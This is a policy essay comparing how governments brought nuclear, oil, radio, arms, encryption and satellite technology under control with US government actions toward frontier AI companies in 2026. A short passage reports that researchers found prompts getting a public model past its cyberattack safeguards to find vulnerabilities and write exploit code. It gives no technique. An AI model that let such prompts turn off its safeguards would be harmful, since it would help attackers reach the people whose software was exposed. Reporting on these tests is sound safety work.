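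Fissile material was scarce, although uranium ore turned out to be fairly common. At first even the ore was hard to get, and a private Belgian mining firm, Union Minière, held the best of it. The company had shipped more than a thousand tonnes from the Congo to a warehouse in New York before the US Army asked for it in 1942, and the Army simply bought it. Turning ore into bomb material took some of the largest factories in the world. A government whose spies stole a bomb design still had to build plutonium plants like those at Hanford. Plutonium was also easier to protect than a design, because guards could weigh the stock to check that none was missing.

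Because there was no market for reactors, Congress could ban private ones without closing any. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that without military money, reactors would have developed slowly and mainly for research, because they were so expensive. That is speculation, but it fits the history. The first reactor was a research project, and the government then built much larger ones to make plutonium. Congress lifted the ban on private ownership after only eight years, once companies could see a use for reactors in producing electricity.

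### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI doesn't meet the first and third conditions, and meets the second only in part.

| Feature | Nuclear technology in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The US government | Mostly private investors |
| Who owns the key capability | The US government | A small number of companies |
| Main physical bottleneck | Plants that make fissile material | Advanced chips and data centres |
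| What a thief can copy | Designs, but not material | Designs and finished models |
| Civilian customers | Almost none | Companies and individuals worldwide |
| Separating civilian from military uses | Partly possible, since bombs need purer material than most reactors | Difficult, since one model can serve both |
| Agreement about the danger | Strong after Hiroshima | Weak |

The historian Adam Tooze considers the difference in funding decisive. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026), he argues that today's dangerous technology runs on private greed and risky debt, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that shut down or took over the leading AI companies would hurt millions of investors, and it would have to pay for what it took. A takeover would still be possible, but far more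 expensive than anything Congress did in 1946.

The government's position is now much weaker in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that the Trump administration launched in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. The programme combines the Department of Energy's computers and data with the work of technology companies. An article in the South China Morning Post argued that the government had gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the programme would leave the rules on ownership and licensing until after it had chosen its partners. DuPont also began work under an informal letter, about nine months before the 1943 memorandum on Hanford that the B Reactor Museum Association describes. But the government was paying for everything at Hanford, so it risked much less by settling the details later.

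Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material in AI. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a government can restrict them at the factory. According to Hatz, proponents of this approach acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium, because a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing from an inventory.

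Controlling chips could therefore help a government limit who trains the next leading model, but it couldn't recover a model that has already got out. Secrecy probably wouldn't make up for this. According to one study in Hatz's review, which draws on the history of Soviet spying, key ideas about AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and rival teams would stay close behind.

The civilian market may be the biggest obstacle to copying the 1946 act. A government that monopolised frontier models would have to cut off their existing customers or serve them itself. The arrangements of 1954 and 1964, under which companies owned reactors and fuel while the state licensed them and kept the weapons, are a closer fit, but they relied on a rough physical distinction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, so regulators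 could let companies have reactor fuel and keep weapons-grade uranium for the state. No measurement distinguishes an AI model that helps a hospital from one that helps plan an air strike.

The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and that the radical plans of 1946 make it easier to discuss ambitious ones today. But the Manhattan Project doesn't prove that a government can take over a mature private industry, because no such industry existed.

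Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy but finds one helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, if others misuse a model after its release. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Her comparison is a warning that state ownership may not spread power more widely, since the United States took nuclear technology away from the Army, kept it away from companies, and still left the decision to use it with one person.

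The nuclear model is also least useful on the question of release, because no nuclear programme ever offered its product to the general public. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks for it. The 1946 act required the president's annual consent before the commission could make atomic weapons, whereas American law in late 2026 requires no official's consent before a company releases a frontier model.

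## What states did with other technologies of military weight

Nuclear technology is the most commonly cited precedent, but one case can't establish a rule. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that governments end up with authority over the national security uses of every technology that has both civil and military uses and alters state power. Besides nuclear technology, it lists the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

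The claim is hard to disprove as worded. A government nearly always decides what its own soldiers and spies may use, so it has some authority over "national security applications" even when a company controls everything else. The claim is interesting only if it means more than that. It seems fair to test whether the government could get the technology on its own terms when the supplier objected, and whether it could keep the technology from others.

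### Privateers and chartered companies

European governments used to delegate some military force to private parties. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) describes how they licensed privateers, private ships that attacked enemy trade, and let trading companies raise armies overseas. Both practices largely disappeared in the nineteenth century. Thomson thinks governments abandoned them mainly because privateers turned to piracy when wars ended and companies started conflicts that governments were held responsible for.

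The English East India Company came closer than any modern firm to being the private military rival that Ben Thompson warns about. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament took power from it gradually, putting a government board over its political decisions in 1784, ending its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and stopping it from trading altogether from 1833. The company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, so Parliament could rewrite the terms without seizing anything. In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's Indian soldiers, the Crown took over its territory and army.

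### Oil and the British stake in Anglo-Persian

Before the First World War, the British navy was switching from coal, which Britain mined, to oil, which it had to import. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company held a concession in Persia and had a pipeline to its refinery at Abadan. In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked the House of Commons for money to buy control of the company. His reasons, according to *Persian Oilfields*, a cabled news report from Papers Past, were that oil prices had almost doubled, that Shell might take over the company, and that ownership would let the government control what it paid for fuel.

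Parliament approved a £2.2 million investment in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, according to Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. Another press report, Papers Past's *Oil for British Navy*, put the company's total capital after the purchase at £4,799,000, with the government holding a narrow majority of the votes. The company had sought the deal and needed the money for pipelines, refineries and tankers. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, notes that the historian Ronald Ferrier credited the company's head, Charles Greenway, with inspiring the investment, though she thinks Ferrier failed to explain how Greenway won over the Foreign Office and the Admiralty.

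The government appointed two directors who could veto decisions affecting foreign or military policy, and promised to leave ordinary business alone. The navy also got a long-term supply contract. The arrangement worked well in the First World War, but it had two weaknesses.

Owning shares in the company gave Britain no authority over the wells, which were in another country. Within weeks of the vote, the MP John Gretton complained in a debate recorded by Hansard that one of the most important wells had since passed into Turkish territory. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. As talks failed that June, the Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the government was concerned for the company, the free world's oil supplies and Persia, in a statement reproduced in The Mossadegh Project's *Blind To the Needs of Their Country* (2022). Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice,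 which ruled in 1952 that it had no jurisdiction. The following year, American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh.

The other weakness appeared during the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Daniel Yergin recounts in *The Prize* (1990) that the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked the company, by then called BP, to favour Britain in its deliveries. The government still owned nearly half of it, but its chairman refused because BP had obligations to other countries too. Heath could have asked Parliament for a law ordering BP to comply, which would not have required the government to own any shares.

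### Radio and the founding of RCA

At the end of the First World War, General Electric (GE) made the best long-distance radio transmitter, the Alexanderson alternator. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it. According to a naval history on the website United States Early Radio History, Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 transmitters. GE preferred to charge royalties, and Marconi then offered another $1 million towards development costs.

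The US Navy feared that a foreign company would control American communications with Europe. Britain had shown the value of such control during the First World War, when the Allies cut the undersea cables that Germany used. The Navy had run the country's radio stations during the war, and Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted the government to own radio outright, but Congress would not make government control permanent.

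Navy officers therefore appealed to GE directly. One of them recalled in the magazine Radio Broadcast that they met its officials in New York on 7 April 1919. After long questioning, GE's Owen Young became convinced that it would be unpatriotic to go ahead with the Marconi deal. But without Marconi, GE had an expensive product and only one other customer, the US government, as the trade magazine TWICE points out. The officers told Young that the Navy would be sympathetic if GE and other American interests formed a company strong enough to deal with Marconi as an equal.

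The government also pressed American Marconi, Marconi's largely British-owned subsidiary, to sell its stations. GE bought them, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed that October with GE as its main shareholder. RCA's rules capped foreign shareholdings at 20 percent, reserved the board for American citizens and let a government representative attend its meetings.

The Navy got what it wanted without a new law or public spending on a company, but the result was a private monopoly with official encouragement. The Justice Department challenged it in 1930, and in 1932 GE and another large shareholder, Westinghouse, agreed to give up their holdings. The state had correctly identified the alternator as the key capability in 1919, but it remained key for less than a decade. Vacuum-tube transmitters using short waves overtook it during the 1920s, and by 1932 it hardly mattered.

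### Private arms makers between the wars

After the First World War, many people partly blamed the companies that had profited from it. In Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant, member states agreed that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections". In 1921 a League commission listed the main accusations against arms makers, including bribing officials, spreading false reports about other countries' forces and using newspapers to stir up war scares. But countries without arms factories feared having nobody to buy from if private sales stopped. Article 8 required the League to take account of their needs, and the League never agreed on a ban.

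In the United States, a Senate committee under Gerald Nye held 93 hearings between 1934 and 1936. It found plenty of bribery and profiteering but little evidence that arms makers had conspired to start wars. Four of its seven members recommended that the government own enough plants to make its own warships, guns and powder, while the other three preferred regulation. Congress chose regulation, and the Neutrality Act of 1935 required arms manufacturers and exporters to register with the government and obtain a licence for each export.

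Britain appointed a Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms, which reported in 1936. Maurice Hankey, the most senior official in defence planning, told it that a state monopoly would leave the country with too little capacity in a war, because private firms could sell abroad in peacetime and so keep more factories and skilled workers. The commission rejected nationalisation and recommended closer government supervision. The government, which was by then rearming, paid for "shadow factories" that car makers such as Austin and Rover ran to produce aircraft and engines. The United States later used the same arrangement of contractor-operated plants to build the atomic bomb.

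In August 1936, Léon Blum's new left-wing government in France passed a law that let it take over arms factories with compensation. It acquired Schneider's gun workshops at Le Creusot and Renault's tank works, among others, and grouped much of the aircraft industry into regional companies in which the state held most of the shares. Some former owners stayed on to run them, including the aircraft designer Marcel Bloch. Aircraft production was poor in 1937 and rose sharply in 1939. Historians disagree about how far nationalisation caused the poor early output, since orders were also small and designs changed often.

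Britain and France made opposite choices about the same industry in the same year, while facing the same likely enemy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* attributes government authority to the "structural logic" of a technology, but the technology was the same in both countries. Something else must explain the difference, most obviously who had won the last election.

### Encryption and the retreat of 2000

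Governments were almost the only users of strong encryption until the 1970s. Then IBM developed a commercial cipher, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely and now protects online payments. Diffie and Landau (2005) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the US government tried to make cryptographic research secret from the moment of discovery, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits. But the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publishing.

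Export controls worked much better. The government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an individual export licence naming the final customer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and separate domestic and foreign versions were expensive to build. Many therefore sold weak encryption everywhere, which limited security in the United States even though Congress had passed no law on domestic encryption.

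The argument was mostly over key length, because each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quickly approve products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Later in the decade, customers wanted 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which offered stronger encryption but left copies of the keys with federal agencies. Technical experts, companies and privacy groups objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that ended the project, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. The idea survived in export rules. From late 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could export 56-bit encryption products if they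 promised to develop a way of recovering the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption products with any key length to most customers after a technical review.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat:

- Online commerce created a demand for encryption that the government couldn't ignore.
- Volunteers around the world wrote and shared software, so no single manufacturer could stop a foreigner from adding strong encryption to it.
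- Courts had begun to treat the text of a program as protected speech. When a grand jury investigated the author of PGP, a free email encryption program, MIT Press published the code as a book, and the government didn't challenge it.
- The armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which export rules were keeping insecure.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* puts most weight on industry's warning that schemes like Clipper would hurt the growth of American technology companies abroad. The warning was persuasive partly because foreigners could write encryption software themselves.

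Congress was also losing patience with the controls. By 1999, five House committees had approved a bill to loosen them, although two of the committees had made it much more restrictive. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its discretion. It kept stricter rules for sales to foreign governments and for products that protect large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

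Diffie and Landau judge that the controls on cryptography succeeded for forty of their fifty years. That is a respectable record for a policy of delay, but it counts against the claim that every such technology ends up under state authority. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* says that cryptography spread "beyond regulatory reach", yet includes it among the technologies that governments brought under control. The government does still choose the encryption for its own secrets, but in that weak sense the claim is true of any technology.

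### Code-breaking by AI in 2026

In the 1990s the NSA worried that private firms would sell codes it couldn't break, but by 2026 it had to worry about firms learning to break codes everyone relied on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks, neither of which threatened systems in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

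The more sensitive findings stayed private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

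Accounts differ on what the NSA did about AI companies' cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 3 December, in which unnamed sources said the agency had asked the two companies weeks earlier to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). A request of some kind seems likely, since two outlets reported one, but there is no public sign of a legal order.

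The companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention a request or announce a pause. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026) reads this as resistance to restrictions on American labs in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, publicly called the companies' cooperation "essential".

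The reported request is closer to the academic committee's voluntary scheme for reviewing papers than to the export controls. But the official review of new models may be voluntary mainly in name. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

Asking for weaknesses in encryption to be kept secret is more likely to work now than in the 1990s, because the government needs only a few companies to agree instead of thousands of programmers. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a foreign lab with a good enough model can find them without stealing anything. Secrecy would therefore do little more than allow time to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

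### Starlink in Ukraine

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. Within days, SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, at a Ukrainian minister's request. Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink to direct artillery and drones. SpaceX could decide where the service worked, and no other supplier could offer anything comparable.

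Two disputed episodes from autumn 2022 are often confused. The first involved a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet at Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast. Isaacson corrected this in September 2023, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Both accounts agree that Musk refused to extend the service, so that is the safest description.

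The second episode took place during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, and that Ukrainian troops lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The allegation remains unproven, but it is much more serious than the first because the supplier would have withdrawn a service from soldiers who were using it.

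Even the undisputed refusal meant that a private executive decided what an army could do. The American government responded by becoming a bigger customer rather than taking over Starlink. In June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, and The New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. That September, the US Space Force awarded SpaceX a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, a military version of the service. American intelligence had already signed a $1.8 billion contract with the company in 2021 for a network of spy satellites, according to Reuters.

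These contracts gave the government control over some uses but made it more dependent on the supplier. After President Trump and Musk quarrelled in June 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's federal contracts for possible cuts. The Wall Street Journal reported that they found most too important to cancel. Denying Starlink to an enemy has also been difficult, as Russian troops obtained terminals through middlemen in other countries.

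### Which conditions went with which outcome

The table applies the two tests to the modern cases.

| Case | Who held the key capability | What the state did | Supply on its own terms? | Kept from others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, Britain, 1914 | Anglo-Persian | Bought a majority stake | Yes in the First World War, no in 1973 | It stopped a Shell takeover but later lost the wells |
| Radio, United States, 1919 | General Electric | Sponsored a private American company | Yes | Yes, until newer transmitters replaced the alternator |
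| Arms, United States and Britain, 1934–36 | Many private firms | Licensed or supervised them | Mostly, by placing orders and funding plants | Partly, through export licences |
| Arms, France, 1936 | Many private firms | Nationalised many of them | Yes, after a slow start | This was not the main aim |
| Encryption, United States, to 2000 | Software companies and volunteers | Controlled exports, then retreated | Yes | For decades, then no |
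| Code-breaking AI, United States, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Reportedly asked for a pause | Unclear | Unclear |
| Satellites, United States, from 2022 | SpaceX | Bought services and some control of use | Partly | Partly |

The factories that states owned outright were generally on their territory and had few civilian customers. This was true of French gun works and of American nuclear plants after the war, but less so of the French aircraft industry. These conditions did not by themselves lead to state ownership, since Britain could have bought the same kind of factories and chose not to.

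States took a stake in a firm or sponsored a company when a foreign buyer might otherwise have got the technology and the firm had something to gain from the state. Anglo-Persian needed capital, and GE needed a customer to replace Marconi. Both deals were fast and fairly cheap because neither company had much reason to resist, so they are weak evidence about a supplier that is already rich and has other buyers.

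Licensing suited industries with many suppliers and a substantial export trade, where the state wanted private firms to keep spare capacity for war. Controls collapsed when a technology was cheap to copy, could be made abroad and had a large civilian market. SpaceX fits neither pattern because it was a single dominant supplier that couldn't easily be copied, and the government bought its cooperation.

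This evidence supports only the weakest form of the claim that every such technology comes under government authority. Governments always found some means of influence, though even ownership did not guarantee obedience, as Heath discovered. They usually got the supplies they needed, but they were much worse at keeping a technology from others for long.

Seven cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and they are not independent. The American, British and French arms inquiries all grew out of anger about the same war, and officials borrowed ideas from abroad. Four of the cases are purely American and a fifth is partly so. Two of the seven are still unfolding.

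The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Writers remember a technology as strategic partly because a government fought over it, so a list of famous examples will make state control look more common than it was. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* draws its examples from cases that support its claim, and the cases here come from well-known disputes, so both leave out technologies that governments were content to buy. A fair test would start with every technology that experts at the time expected to change the balance of power, whatever governments later did about it. These would include undersea telegraph cables, most of which private companies owned before the First World War, and computer chips, which American firms have designed and sold throughout the industry's history.

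## The means by which governments take control of private technology

Governments have bought shares in oil companies, licensed arms exports and taken over gun factories. The American government has modern versions of these powers, and in 2026 it used or threatened several of them against AI companies. The table lists the powers roughly in order of how much they take from the firm.

| Means | Main American legal basis | What the firm must do | Recent use |
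|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Procurement law and presidential instructions to agencies | Accept the government's conditions if it wants the sale | Memorandum on AI for national security, June 2026 |
| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Keep an invention in a patent application secret | More than 6,000 orders in force in the mid-2020s |
| Compulsory order | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Fill defence orders before other customers' | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
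| Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Get a licence before foreigners receive the technology | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Review before release | An executive order, voluntary on paper | Let officials test a model before its launch | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 |
| Shareholding | A deal with the company, using money from Congress | Whatever the shares' votes and terms require | Intel, August 2025 |
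| Nationalisation | A statute, with payment | Hand over the firm or its assets | No recent case involving an American technology company |

### Conditions on a sale

The mildest way for a government to control a technology is to buy it only on certain terms. President Trump set such terms for military and intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must make sure that no company can stop them using an AI system they depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. If a supplier repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts and subcontracts as far as the law allows. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year.

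Much of this would barely affect Anthropic, because it has no such power over Claude Gov. But an official could read the ban on being able to "prevent use" as covering any model trained to refuse some tasks, and every leading American developer trains its models that way. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that the government had also proposed terms for all federal AI purchases that would let it use the tools however it chose.

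A company that doesn't need the government's money can ignore purchasing terms. The memorandum reduces this problem by instructing agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, so that one company's refusal doesn't leave them without a model.

### Secrecy orders and compulsory orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office must order an invention kept secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed. While it is in force, the inventor gets no patent and can go to prison for disclosing the invention, but can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had designed, and the government withdrew it within months after academics protested.

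The Invention Secrecy Act covers only inventions in patent applications. AI companies mostly keep their methods secret rather than patent them, so officials who want to prevent the release of a training method or a code-breaking result usually have to ask the company not to disclose it, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026. Congress has passed no rules for AI like those of 1946, which made nuclear data secret regardless of who discovered it.

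The Defense Production Act lets the US president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them first, and wilful refusal is a crime. The Pentagon puts priority ratings on about 300,000 orders a year, mostly for ordinary goods from willing suppliers. Another part of the act lets the government demand information from industry, and the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report large training runs.

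Hegseth's threat to use the act to get Claude without its restrictions would have been harder to carry out. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a new product and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. The department can also override either ground for refusal. An order to retrain the model might also have raised a free speech problem, if judges saw choices about what Claude says as the company's own expression.

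### The June 2026 export order

The government went much further under export law. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also notify a single company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

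Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

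At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The letter didn't apply to American users, but they lost access as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An IP address may show that a user is in Chicago, but not whether she is French. Guessing would have been reckless, since wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone.

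Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and had found that other public models could discover the same flaws. In later tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

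Whether Anthropic's tests answer the government's concern depends on what the controls are for. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls on capabilities that a rival can't get elsewhere from controls on any sensitive capability, however common. If the government intended the first kind, the order achieved almost nothing. The case for the broader kind is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, but nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. The government published no standard, so it is hard to know which kind it intended. Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would have been a better reason for urgency, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

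The order's legal basis also looks weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first was a power in the 2018 act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians.

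A more basic difficulty is whether using a model is an export at all. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the model with ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code, which people can read, but not the finished code that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it. A person who types a question into Fable receives neither the source code nor the finished code.

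The government's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. That risk is real, but it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreigner. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

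Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds its case persuasive because export controls have long covered software, and because a cautious official stops a transfer before settling the technical argument. That is a reasonable defence of a short emergency order, but a less convincing defence of this one, which gave no details of the danger and lasted nearly three weeks.

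On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

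Anthropic also promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating it and offered no hearing or appeal.

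Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later. HSF Kramer concludes that companies may get better results by cooperating with officials than by going to court. That is probably right for a company losing money every day. But Anthropic's choice also left the government with all the power it had claimed, and the next company to get such a letter will know little more about whether it is lawful.

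### Review before release

Government scientists were already testing unreleased models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements with developers, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave the security agencies a larger role in overseeing AI models. The NSA's director uses a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does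 not create any mandatory licensing.

After what happened to Fable, a request from the government was hard to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

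Critics on both left and right say this amounts to a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as involuntary preapproval. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have set up a real licensing system without a statute. The government therefore gets much of the effect of a licence without asking Congress to authorise licensing, and a developer that complies with a request has no formal decision to challenge in court.

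The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers worried that the rules would favour the largest. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

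American models with open weights are reportedly exempt from the US frontier model review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is a strange gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools away from foreign rivals, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

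### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The task force will coordinate federal policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

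*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted at the time that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. The charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

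A president can't give a task force powers that Congress hasn't granted, so this one has to rely on the considerable powers its members already hold. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and Michael has a say in what the Pentagon buys. A developer that reports an incident late may have broken no law, but it would antagonize officials who hold these powers. The task force also builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", so presumably it can't be enforced in court.

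### What a public stake would buy

Trump has also suggested part-ownership. On 5 June he said the United States might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership with them "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had made a similar argument days earlier, wants the public to own 50 percent. Altman suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

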